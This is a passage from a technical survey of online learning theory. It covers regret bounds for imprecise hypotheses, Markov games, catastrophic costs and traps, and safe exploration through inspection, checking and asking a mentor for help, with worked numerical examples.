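The best action in hindsight is a stricter comparator. If B gives a reward of 0.9 in 9,900 rounds and 0.3 in the other 100, always taking B gives a total of 8,940. An agent that always takes A gets 6,000, yet it has no regret against the vague hypothesis.

With two actions, Exp3 gives a better guarantee. Its regret against the best fixed action is at most about 167, and that action earns at least the maximin value of every true hypothesis, so the same bound applies to maximin regret. As Kosoy notes, adversarial bandit algorithms already handle problems with few actions. Imprecise models are useful when there are too many actions to estimate separately.

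When episodes are long, an agent may be unable to guarantee low regret against the best policy in hindsight within a practical number of episodes. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, studied an agent that plays an episodic game without seeing its opponent's actions. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, report the earlier paper's lower bound on hindsight regret as order min(√(2^H T), T) for T episodes of H steps. For H = 30, this means worst-case regret grows linearly for roughly the first billion episodes.

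A combination lock shows how this can happen. One fixed sequence of H binary choices gives a slightly higher reward than all the others. The agent could find it one choice at a time if it could see after each step whether it was still on track. But the opponent secretly swaps the labels "on track" and "off track" at random, so the agent learns only from the reward at the end. It therefore faces a bandit problem with 2^H actions. Seeing the opponent's actions doesn't remove the difficulty in general, according to *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022).

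The maximin value avoids the problem because the comparator gets credit only for rewards that the opponent can't withhold. The opponent could have chosen not to reward the code, so the extra reward doesn't count, even if the opponent rewards it in every episode.

### Choosing actions that pay or inform

When the agent has many hypotheses, it needs actions that either yield high rewards or reveal which hypotheses are false. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient in 2021 to measure how well an agent can combine the two. Their version covers only ordinary models, and Appel and Kosoy extend it to imprecise ones.

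Their version, the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, starts from an estimate M̂ of the outcome distribution of each action. Let D²(M̂(a) → M(a)) be the squared Hellinger distance from that estimate to the nearest distribution in M's set for action a. (Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.) The distance is zero if the set contains the estimate, because M could then produce exactly what the agent expects to see. The coefficient is

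dec_ε(M̂) = min over p, max over w, of Σ_M w(M) · E_p[max_b f_M(b) − r̂(a)],

subject to Σ_M w(M) · E_p[D²(M̂(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here p gives the probability of each action a, r̂(a) is its estimated reward, and w assigns the hypotheses weights that add up to at most 1. The agent picks p first. The maximum then selects the hypotheses that predict the most reward above the estimated reward, among those that the agent's actions would hardly distinguish from the estimate. The cutoff is "fuzzy" because a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, with half the weight.

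In the example with payments of 0 or 1, suppose the agent estimates that A pays 0.6 on average and B only 0.3. If it never takes B, it can't find out whether B really pays 0.9. Taking B with probability p lowers its estimated reward by 0.3p. The squared distance between payment rates of 0.3 and 0.9 is about 0.216, so the sharp hypothesis can have a weight of at most ε²/(0.216p), and each unit of weight adds another 0.3. The agent therefore minimises

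0.3p + 0.3ε²/(0.216p).

The best p is about 2.15ε, and the coefficient is about 1.29ε. For ε = 0.02, the agent takes B about 4% of the time.

Estimations to Decisions, the algorithm built on this coefficient, repeats four steps:

1. Get an estimate M̂ from a separate estimation algorithm.
2. Find the probabilities p that minimise the coefficient over the hypotheses still in play.
3. Draw an action from p and observe the outcome.
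4. Drop any hypothesis whose total squared distance from the estimates so far exceeds a limit β.

If dec_ε is the coefficient for the worst possible estimate, the regret is at most

2T · dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimator must keep its total squared distance from every true hypothesis below β and the total amount by which it overstates rewards below α. For ordinary models the first condition ensures the second, but imprecise models need both. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 has zero distance from the hypothesis but overstates the reward by 0.1 in every round.

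### Estimating by prediction market

Appel and Kosoy's estimator resembles the market in logical induction, described earlier. Each hypothesis has a bettor, which bets only if the market's estimate lies outside the hypothesis's set. Suppose the market's estimate of the chance that B pays is 50%. The bettor for "B pays 90% of the time" then makes a bet that multiplies its wealth by about 1.45 if B pays and 0.55 if it doesn't. These multipliers average 1 if the market's estimate is right, but 1.36 if the hypothesis is true. The bettor for the vague hypothesis doesn't bet, because 50% is within that hypothesis's range.

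In each round the algorithm chooses the estimate so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. With n hypotheses, each bettor starts with about 1/(2n) of the wealth, so its wealth can grow by a factor of at most about 2n. The market therefore can't stay far from a true hypothesis for long, and β is at most ln(2n/δ). Another bettor, the pessimist, gains when actual rewards fall short of the estimates, which limits α to order √T. For infinite classes, the estimator covers the class with finitely many hypotheses and enlarges their sets slightly, so that whenever a hypothesis in the class is true, one of the finitely many is also true.

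This method is general, but its bound can be loose. In the example with two hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the theorem's bound is at least about 1,250 for any δ, far higher than the bounds for Exp3 or the simple test.

### Which classes can an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm has regret of order T^q for some q below 1, whichever hypothesis is true. A class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and some estimator has errors of order T^p for some p below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, as 1/ln(1/ε) does, the class is not learnable, though regret could still grow slightly more slowly than T, for example as T/ln T.

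The bounds settle whether a power below 1 is possible, but usually not which one. This table leaves out estimation errors and logarithms.

| Coefficient shrinks as | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | the theorem doesn't apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For ordinary models, Foster and colleagues have much tighter lower bounds.

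### Imprecise linear bandits

Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The average number of residents who drive out for leisure is steady, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis can specify the average total without specifying how drivers split between the two destinations. The timings form a continuous range, so Exp3 can't treat them as separate actions. Methods for adversarial linear bandits don't apply either, since many drivers may change destination when one light's timing passes some threshold.

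In Kosoy's linear version, a hypothesis is a point in a space of Z dimensions and constrains the average outcome with W linear equations. The algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and selects the one with the highest maximin value. It repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome can narrow the set substantially, then selects again. If the selected hypothesis is true, the agent earns at least that hypothesis's maximin value, so lower rewards are evidence against it.

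When there are finitely many outcomes, the regret is of order Z²(1/s + 1)R√(WT), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of actions. R measures the scale of the hypotheses, and s is the sine of the angle at which a hypothesis's equations meet the boundary of the possible distributions. If the angle is small, a point can satisfy the equations and lie just outside the possible distributions, yet be far from everything the hypothesis allows. Appel and Kosoy reduce Z² to Z, which makes the bound ten times lower when Z is 10.

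The restriction to equations is important. Kosoy reports, without giving the argument, that regret bounds are often poor when each hypothesis only limits an expected reward by an inequality, such as "the expected reward of this action is at least θ". The example with actions A and B avoids this problem because it has so few actions.

### Episodes with hidden opponents

For episodic problems, Appel and Kosoy use robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a convex set of distributions over the reward and next state. They treat each episode as one round and each policy as one action. With S states and A actions per state, their regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound by Tian and colleagues is of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3).

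Part of the difference between the two bounds comes from how they scale rewards. Appel and Kosoy assume, roughly, that an episode's expected total reward can be kept to at most 1, while Tian and colleagues allow totals of up to H. On the same scale, Tian and colleagues' bound shrinks by a factor of H, and Appel and Kosoy's is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A. For the delivery robot, with S = 20, A = 5 and H = 10, that is 6.4 billion episodes. For the first 4 million episodes, Appel and Kosoy's bound exceeds T and so guarantees nothing. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T.

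Liu and colleagues object that the two bounds use different comparators. In Appel and Kosoy's model, nature responds to the action the agent actually takes, whereas the players in Tian and colleagues' game move at the same time. Suppose the agent and its opponent each choose a side of a coin, and the agent wins 1 if they match. By randomising, the agent can guarantee 1/2 on average if both choose at once, but only 0 if the opponent sees its coin first. If the comparator is 0, an agent that never wins has zero regret. The objection seems right. One could treat every possible randomisation as a separate action, as Kosoy's 2024 framework does, but A would then be infinite and the episodic bound would be useless.

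Liu and colleagues also propose a stronger comparator, the empirical Nash value. It is the maximin value of the game when the opponent is limited, in each state, to the strategies it used there during the T episodes. If the opponent never changes its policy, this equals the value of the best policy in hindsight, so the agent must exploit a predictable opponent to keep its regret low. Their algorithm has regret of order √T in that case and T^(2/3) in the worst case.

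The T^(2/3) arises because such algorithms evaluate early steps using estimates of later costs, and these estimates lag behind the actual costs. Suppose a state at the second step costs 0 for 9,536 episodes and 1 for the last 464. Its running average cost stays below 0.05, so the estimated costs in those last episodes total about 11, while the actual costs total 464.

*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) removes this lag and achieves worst-case regret of order H^(3/2) S√(AT) against the same stronger comparator. The formula isn't directly comparable with Appel and Kosoy's, because S now counts the states at each step separately and rewards are on the larger scale. The method weighs many complete tables of predicted future costs against one another, and adjusts the weights in each state to limit the damage from the worst possible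 transitions. This is impractical, because even with 20 states in all, 10 steps and 10,000 episodes, the upper limit on the number of tables is about 10^100.

### Caution, resets and lasting harm

Imprecise hypotheses come from infra-Bayesianism, a generalisation of Bayesian reasoning that Kosoy and Appel have developed since 2020. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first small agent of this kind, for problems without states. In one test, nature chooses an average reward between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first action and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always takes the second, so its average reward can fall short of the better action's by up to 0.3 a round. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first action can fall short by up to 0.5, although one with a uniform prior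 would also choose the second.

In another test, the better of two actions sometimes carried a small risk of a −1,000 reward. When almost all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safety. When almost all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Aryal and colleagues say their regret bounds are still linear.

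Appel and Kosoy's guarantee also depends on where one round ends and the next begins, because a hypothesis has the same sets in every round, whatever the agent did before. In the fishing example, a small catch earns 0.8 or 0.1 and a large one 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the previous day's catch. If each day is a round, the maximin choice is a large catch, which guarantees only 0.2. If each round is a 30-day month, a month of small catches earns at least 23.3, or about 0.78 a day, because the previous month can reduce earnings only on the first day.

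Longer rounds don't help if the harm is permanent. Suppose one action could reduce all later rewards to 0. Every true hypothesis must then allow a reward of 0 for every action in every round, so its maximin value is 0. This means an agent can take the ruinous action in the first round and still have no regret.

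## Can an agent learn about catastrophic costs without paying them?

Appel and Kosoy's guarantee permits a ruinous first action. Bounds with stricter comparators can also fail, either because one cost is so large that the bound is meaningless or because one action leads to a trap.

### Costs too large to average out

Regret bounds scale with the largest possible cost. In the running example (K = 10, T = 10,000), Exp3's bound rises from 679 to about 6.8 × 10^22 if a catastrophe can cost 10^20. The bound then guarantees average regret below 1 per round only after about 5 × 10^41 rounds. A better algorithm can't remove the factor of 10^20, because an adversary can multiply every cost in the lower-bound construction by the same amount.

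Learning is no easier when a disaster affects every action equally. Suppose a flood adds the same huge cost to every action in some rounds. Under full information, the agent sees that its options differ only slightly, and some algorithms have regret that depends only on those differences. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016), in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, prove that no algorithm can achieve this under bandit feedback, where the agent sees only the cost of the action it chose. Such an agent can't tell whether a high cost came from the flood or from its choice.

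If costs have no upper limit, a single careless try can be catastrophic. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that sees a random situation in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. The further the situation is from familiar ones, the worse committing may turn out. If the average distance from familiar situations is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms often start this way, by taking every action once.

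### One door to heaven, one to hell

The second problem remains even when no cost exceeds 1. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent has two actions. One leads to a state where every later round costs 0, and the other to a state where every later round costs 1. The agent can't leave either state, and nothing it sees beforehand shows which action leads where.

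Suppose the agent takes action 1 first with probability p. If action 1 leads to Hell, the agent's expected regret is p(T − 1). If action 2 does, it is (1 − p)(T − 1). These add up to T − 1, so in one of the two worlds the regret is at least (T − 1)/2, or about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Unlike the earlier trap example, this one doesn't require an adversary that knows the agent's probabilities, because two fixed worlds are enough. No algorithm can do better, because the agent can only learn which action leads to Hell by taking an action it can't undo.

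In effect, a trap is a single action with a cost of T, so the "largest cost" grows as fast as the game.

### Leaving the damage out of the score

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that this assumption is implicit in the goal of sublinear regret, since an agent can make arbitrarily many serious mistakes as long as its average regret goes to zero.

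A common assumption is that the environment resets. If the 10,000 rounds consist of 100 episodes of 100 rounds, an agent that enters Hell in the first episode loses 99 and can avoid it in the other 99 episodes. Its expected regret is then about 50 instead of 5,000. Another common assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other, so a mistake loses at most the reward missed on the way back. Both assumptions are reasonable for a simulator or a warehouse robot, but neither holds in surgery, where some harm to the patient is permanent.

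A less obvious approach is to define regret differently. Some definitions compare the agent with the best policy only from the states the agent actually reached. As Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out, an agent that enters Hell then counts as successful, because all its actions are equivalent from there on. Its regret is zero even though it has incurred an avoidable cost of 9,999. Ordinary regret had the same fault in the fishing example, but here the loss is permanent. A theorem that bounds this kind of regret can be correct and useful for other purposes, but it can't show that an agent avoids catastrophes.

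### Inspecting the agent before it acts

An agent that can't learn about a trap by trying it needs another source of information. Paul Christiano proposed one in a 2016 post, which he republished as *Learning with catastrophes* (2019). An agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent saw and did. An inspector, which Christiano calls an oracle, can judge whether a transcript is catastrophic. The inspector can't intervene during a real episode, but it can judge invented transcripts, even before the agent has acted.

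A single catastrophe in a real episode means failure, so the guarantee covers both the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. The comparator is the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

With unlimited inspections, any learning algorithm can be made safe by repeating two steps before each episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the inspector.
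2. If one is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and start again.

The number of corrections is at most the time the algorithm needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

If an agent passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%, but only for situations drawn from the same source as the tests. Even then, three failures in the next 10,000 episodes would not be surprising. An exhaustive search doesn't need to assume that future situations come from the same source, because it has already covered all of them, however unusual.

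The search is infeasible in practice because an agent that makes 100 yes-or-no observations can meet about 10^30 different sequences. Christiano instead proposes adversarial training, in which a second learner plays the environment and gets a reward for provoking a catastrophe. The agent moves on to a real episode only after the adversary has failed to win any of N practice games. The guarantee is only as good as the adversary's ability to provoke catastrophes, and Christiano doesn't think the method can work on its own.

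He also assumes that some policy is never catastrophic whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah objects in a comment on the post that this is a strong assumption. If the inspector judges only by what happened, no policy is safe in an environment that could produce a disaster regardless of the agent's behaviour. The inspector therefore has to judge the decision as well as the outcome. That seems right, but it makes the job harder, because the inspector must know which decisions were foreseeably dangerous. In the Heaven or Hell example, inspection helps only if the inspector already knows where each action leads, so it places the missing knowledge outside the agent rather than refuting the impossibility argument.

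### Testing where the danger is

On 29 October 2016, Ryan Carey posted *Online Learning 2*, which turns a similar idea into a bandit problem and credits it to Jessica Taylor. The agent first has an exploration phase in which catastrophic choices do no harm, because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers merely evaluate them. It then picks one action to use from then on. Each action's payoff is

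reward − risk/τ,

where risk is the action's risk of catastrophe and τ is the risk tolerance. At τ = 10^−20, a certain catastrophe costs 10^20.

If the agent tests its actions on ordinary situations, the number of tests it needs grows as 1/τ², because rare dangers almost never appear. Carey instead has the agent sample situations from a guess about where each action is likely to be catastrophic. The guess needs only a "grain of truth", which means it gives every situation at least 1/*a* of that situation's probability among the truly dangerous cases. The agent corrects for the unusual sampling with importance weights and caps the penalty at about *a* times the largest reward. The cap is harmless because a penalty that large already rules the action out.

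The number of tests then grows as a² instead of 1/τ². For ten actions, a = 100, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the number is about 57 million, ignoring constants, compared with 5 × 10^43. According to a reply under the post, the square is almost certainly unnecessary.

Carey concedes that such a guess may be very hard to find for every action. He also notes that the method fails if the system can escape its simulation, because mistakes in the exploration phase can then cause harm.

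### Checking or acting

The next post in the series drops the separate exploration phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks in each round. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses one of K actions and either checks it or takes it for real. A check reveals the action's reward and risk but earns nothing, while taking the action yields its payoff, including any catastrophe, without revealing anything.

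The agent starts with an estimate of how often each action needs checking. The ideal checking probability is the smaller of risk/(zτ) and 1, where z is the expected catastrophe cost that the agent will tolerate in one round. The agent also has a base checking rate γ. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw an action using Exp3, the bandit algorithm described at the start.
2. Check it with probability b, which is the larger of γ and the estimated checking probability.
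3. After a check, calculate the capped payoff, reward − min(risk/τ, z), divide it by b, and pass the result to Exp3.
4. After a real action, pass 0 to Exp3.

Dividing by b keeps the estimates correct on average. For τ = 10^−20, z = 10, γ = 0.1 and exact estimates, the checking probabilities are as follows.

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected cost | Capped cost | Checking probability |
|---|---|---|---|
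| 10^−21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 × 10^−20 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10^−19 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 10^18 | 10 | 1 |

The cap changes the cost only in the last row, where the agent always checks and so never incurs the real cost. In every round where the agent might act, the capped and true costs are equal. The cap can only raise the comparator's payoff, which makes the comparator harder to beat. The agent's true regret is therefore no larger than its regret on the capped problem, where no cost exceeds z, so the 10^20 no longer appears in the bound.

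The agent must also avoid checking too often. The post assumes that one action is always free of risk, so the best action's total capped payoff is at least 0, and the total for an agent with low regret can't be far below 0. The agent's rewards add up to at most T, so its capped catastrophe costs add up to at most about T plus its regret. Each ideal checking probability is the capped cost divided by z, so these probabilities add up to at most roughly T/z.

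### Where T^(5/6) comes from

Leaving out K and constants, three amounts have to stay small:

- the regret from noisy estimates, (z/γ)√T, because dividing by a checking probability as low as γ can turn a cost of z into z/γ;
- the checks that risky actions require, T/z;
- the base checks, γT.

Raising the cap or lowering the base rate reduces the number of checks but makes the estimates noisier. Setting z = T^(1/6) and γ = T^(−1/6) makes all three equal to T^(5/6). Regret and the number of checks are then both of order T^(5/6) with high probability, however severe a catastrophe is.

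For T = 1,000,000, z is 10, γ is 0.1 and each amount is 100,000. Carey hoped to get closer to T^(2/3), or 10,000, which is the rate for games that are globally but not locally observable. The comparison is natural because this agent also has to give up reward to learn anything.

Some of the gap looks easy to close. The proof allows for estimates as large as z/γ, but the agent often checks actions with high capped costs, so it never divides those costs by a number as small as γ. Using the estimates' mean squares instead, as in the standard proof for Exp3, makes the noise term about z√T. Setting z = T^(1/4) and γ = T^(−1/4) then gives an expected regret of order T^(3/4), or about 31,600, at least against an oblivious adversary.

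The proof also has a gap because it treats Exp3's bound, which holds on average over the agent's random draws, as if it held in every run. Exp3.P, the variant with a high-probability bound, should fix this and change the rate only by logarithmic factors.

The bound's constants are large, however. With ten actions and a million rounds, the Exp3 term alone is about 1.4 million. An agent that checked every action and never did anything would have regret of at most 1 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this horizon. The term is smaller than T only after about 6 million rounds.

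### How much the assumptions do

Carey says that many systems can avoid catastrophe by staying still, but that self-driving cars and spy drones cannot. If every action in some stretch of the game carries a serious risk, the agent has to check in every round and earns nothing.

A safe action is not enough by itself, though. Liaw and Plaut prove this for their agent, which can always abstain but can't check beforehand what committing would do. Suppose there are T rounds, and committing earns 1 each time in one world and loses about T each time in another. An agent that never commits has a regret of T in the first world, and one that commits even once has a regret of about T in the second. The agent can't tell the worlds apart until it commits, so its expected regret is at least about T/2 in one of them.

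Carey's theorem relies mainly on the checks and the estimates that trigger them. Each estimate must be at least as high as the ideal checking probability, and the estimates must total at most H times the total of the ideal probabilities, for some constant H.

Violating the first condition even once can be ruinous. In the example above, suppose an action has a 1% risk of catastrophe but the agent estimates the risk as 0. The agent then checks with probability 0.1 and acts with probability 0.9, at an expected cost of 9 × 10^17. The bound is independent of the catastrophe's size only because the agent is assumed never to overlook a catastrophe.

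An agent could satisfy the first condition by always estimating 1, but it would then check in every round. The second condition rules this out, but as stated it is very strict. If none of the actions the agent chooses carries any risk, the ideal total is 0 and the agent may not make a single unnecessary check. Allowing T^(5/6) unnecessary checks would fix this without changing the rate. Even so, an agent that meets both conditions already knows roughly where the dangers are, and it uses Exp3 to learn which of the tolerable actions performs best.

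The check must also reveal the risk as a number, which makes it closer to an expert's risk assessment than to a trial run. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that in the real world one observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. If a check were a trial run in a simulator, then at a risk of 10^−19 it would almost always end well, and even a failure would be recorded as a cost of only 10 because of the cap. The average recorded cost would be 10^−18, when the true expected cost is 10.

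### Small steps from familiar cases

Other theoretical work that gives the agent a safe fallback action usually assumes that each round's harm is bounded and that the fallback is safe by a known margin. Suppose average harm must stay below 0.1, the fallback causes 0.05, and no action can cause more than 1. The agent can then try unknown actions in 5% of rounds and stay within the limit. If an action can cause harm of 10^20, the same margin allows almost no exploration.

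Liaw and Plaut assume instead that the reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. Suppose a delivery drone earns a positive reward in the winds it trained in, and each extra kilometre per hour lowers the reward by at most 0.2. At 25 km/h above the familiar range, a flight can lose at most 5, so the drone can try one and learn the actual loss without risking a catastrophe.

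Their algorithm always abstains beyond a maximum distance from familiar situations, and this distance grows with the horizon. Within that distance, it divides the situations into small bins and commits in each bin until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. Like Carey's cap, the maximum distance limits how much harm one experiment can do. For situations drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the regret is sublinear, and the agent needs neither checks nor risk estimates.

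This approach assumes gradual change. That assumption fits a drone that loses a little stability with each extra gust, but it fits a rotor that works perfectly up to some wind speed and then snaps only if the permitted rate of change is enormous. The maximum loss from one flight grows in proportion to that rate.

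## Does asking for help give a guarantee when mistakes are permanent?

An agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem in one round by asking someone who knows where the two actions lead. The models in this section include such a person, a mentor whom the agent can ask to choose its action in any round. An agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor but saves the mentor no work. A useful guarantee therefore has to keep both the regret and the number of requests sublinear.

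### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a regret bound for an agent that can fall into traps and never gets a reset. The agent starts with N hypotheses, which it considers equally likely, and one of them is true. Each hypothesis describes where every action leads, in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and also how the mentor behaves. Under every hypothesis the mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

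- it never takes an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run;
- it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability of more than ε.

The mentor can otherwise be quite poor. With ε = 0.1, it may choose a safe but mediocre action almost nine times out of ten.

The agent works in blocks of rounds:

1. At the start of a block, draw one hypothesis according to the current probabilities.
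2. In each round, look up the best action under that hypothesis. Take it if, under every hypothesis still in play, the mentor might take it too. Otherwise delegate, which means letting the mentor act and watching what it does.
3. Update the probabilities, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, suppose the agent samples the hypothesis that action 1 leads to Heaven. The mentor would never take action 1 under the other hypothesis, so the agent delegates to the mentor. The mentor's choice then shows which hypothesis is true, and the agent needs no more help.

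Delegation is rare because the agent learns from each delegation. The agent usually delegates because the mentor takes the proposed action with probability above ε under some hypotheses and never takes it under others. Each group of hypotheses has a total probability of at least η, so watching the mentor provides information of at least order ηε on average. The agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order (ln N)/(ηε).

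A lower threshold η means more delegations but makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis. The probability of discarding it is at most about ηN, and an agent that does so may then enter a trap. The agent accepts this small risk because it might never stop asking for help if it waited for certainty.

Kosoy uses a discount factor γ, so a reward n rounds away counts γ^n times as much as one now, and the agent in effect plans for about H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. With the best η and block length, the agent delegates only on the order of H^(1/4) times. Its total regret is of order H^(3/4), which is of order H^(−1/4) as a share of the highest possible reward.

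Regret is measured against the best policy, not the mentor's. The agent can do better than its mentor because it uses the mentor only to learn which actions are safe, then works out for itself which of them is best.

### How long the agent has to plan ahead

The constants in the bound are large. For K actions, the regret is at most CΞ(1 − γ)^(1/4), where C is an unspecified constant and

Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + K) · (t̄ + 1))^(1/4).

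Here t̄ is roughly the number of rounds' reward that a recoverable mistake can cost, averaged over the hypotheses.

With 10 hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 1 and C = 1, Ξ is about 86. Regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound is informative only when 1 − γ is below about 2 × 10^(−8), which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 55 million rounds. Doubling the number of hypotheses makes the required horizon about 83 times longer.

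Much of this comes from covering the worst hypothesis, which Kosoy does by bounding the regret averaged over all N hypotheses and then multiplying by N. A designer who trusts the uniform prior can use the averaged bound instead, which is a tenth as large here and becomes informative at a horizon of about 5,500 rounds.

At an effective horizon of 10^12 rounds, the worst-case bound falls to 8.6% of the highest possible reward. The matching bound on delegations puts the probability of more than 3.8 million of them at no more than 19%. For one person, 3.8 million requests is a lot, but it is fewer than one in every 260,000 rounds.

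### Chances of survival multiply

Kosoy's bound requires a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell do not assume such a list. Their agent sees an input in each round, such as a patient's measurements, and either acts or asks for help. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet.

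The product of the payoffs is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. This is a much stricter standard than sublinear regret. If the agent adds a 1% risk in each round, its average regret looks small, but its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 2 × 10^(−44). To keep the total added risk below 1%, it can add a risk of only about one in a million per round. The goal is therefore subconstant regret, meaning total regret that goes to zero as the horizon T grows.

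The agent never observes a payoff and learns entirely from the mentor's answers.

Those answers are useful only if they carry over to other inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call the assumption that they do local generalisation. Write μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a on input x, and m(x) for the mentor's action. For some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance from x to x′).

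Under this assumption, if the mentor orders a biopsy for a 3.0 mm spot on an X-ray, ordering one for a 3.1 mm spot is almost as safe as whatever the mentor would have done there. The assumption fails if the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm and size is the only measurement. It may still hold with a better description of the case that places the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the description, only how far a new input is from the old ones.

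### Why similar cases aren't enough

Even with local generalisation, a catastrophe can be almost certain if the agent makes only a sublinear number of requests for help. In the proof, the agent has two actions, and its inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, one action is always safe, while the other is safe at the edges but carries a risk of up to L/(2f) in the middle. A separate coin toss for each section determines which action is always safe.

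The agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. Suppose it asks 10,000 times in 10^8 rounds and there are a million sections. It then gets answers for at most 1% of the sections and must guess in the rest. Half its guesses are wrong, and with L = 1 each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 4 million. These risks add up to about 12.4, so the agent's probability of surviving is about four in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive.

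The number of sections has to lie between the number of requests and the number of rounds. If there were too few sections, the agent could ask about every one, and if there were as many sections as rounds, each would be so narrow that the total risk stayed at about L/8. For any sublinear number of requests, the adversary can choose a number of sections in this range that pushes the agent's regret towards 1.

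This result holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance. The problem is hopeless because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated.

### Few mistakes, each close to a known case

The agent therefore needs to know a policy class that contains the mentor's policy and is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use two standard measures of simplicity:

- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. If it is finite, the inputs can be adversarial.
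- The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. If only this is finite, the inputs must be "smooth", meaning that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

In the earlier example, where the adversary always presents the midpoint, the rules have one unknown boundary on a line. Such rules have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. Smoothness helps because the adversary can no longer present the exact midpoint.

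The algorithm combines Hedge with a test of familiarity:

1. Replace the policy class with a finite list of policies that approximates it.
2. In each round, ask the mentor with probability p, and lower the weight of every policy on the list that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, draw a policy according to the weights. Take its action if the agent has a recorded case within distance r in which the mentor took the same action. If not, ask.

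Hedge limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would have done, and the familiarity test limits the harm from each departure. By local generalisation, each such mistake adds a risk of at most Lr. The total added risk is therefore at most Lr times the number of mistakes, and this bound can shrink because r can fall faster than the number of mistakes grows.

For one-dimensional inputs and T = 1,000,000, the best choice is r = 0.0001 and p = 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, so the total added risk is about 0.01. For T = 10^9, it makes about 1,000 mistakes, but r falls to 0.000001, so the total is about 0.001. In general, for n-dimensional inputs, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and requests grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For one-dimensional inputs and T = 1,000,000, the agent makes about 100,000 requests, nearly all of them from the random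 checks in step 2.

Within a single game, every mistake adds to the total risk. The total can still go to zero as games get longer. An agent preparing for a longer game uses a stricter test of familiarity from the first round, so its total risk by the end is lower.

Both parts are necessary. Without local generalisation, one mistake could be fatal, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension are then not enough for a guarantee.

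### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Avoiding harm can't be an agent's only aim, since a surgeon could achieve that by refusing every operation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended their paper by asking whether an agent could also earn high reward in a Markov decision process with permanent effects and no resets, while keeping both regret and requests for help sublinear. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues show that it can, even with infinitely many states. They use three reductions, each turning an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

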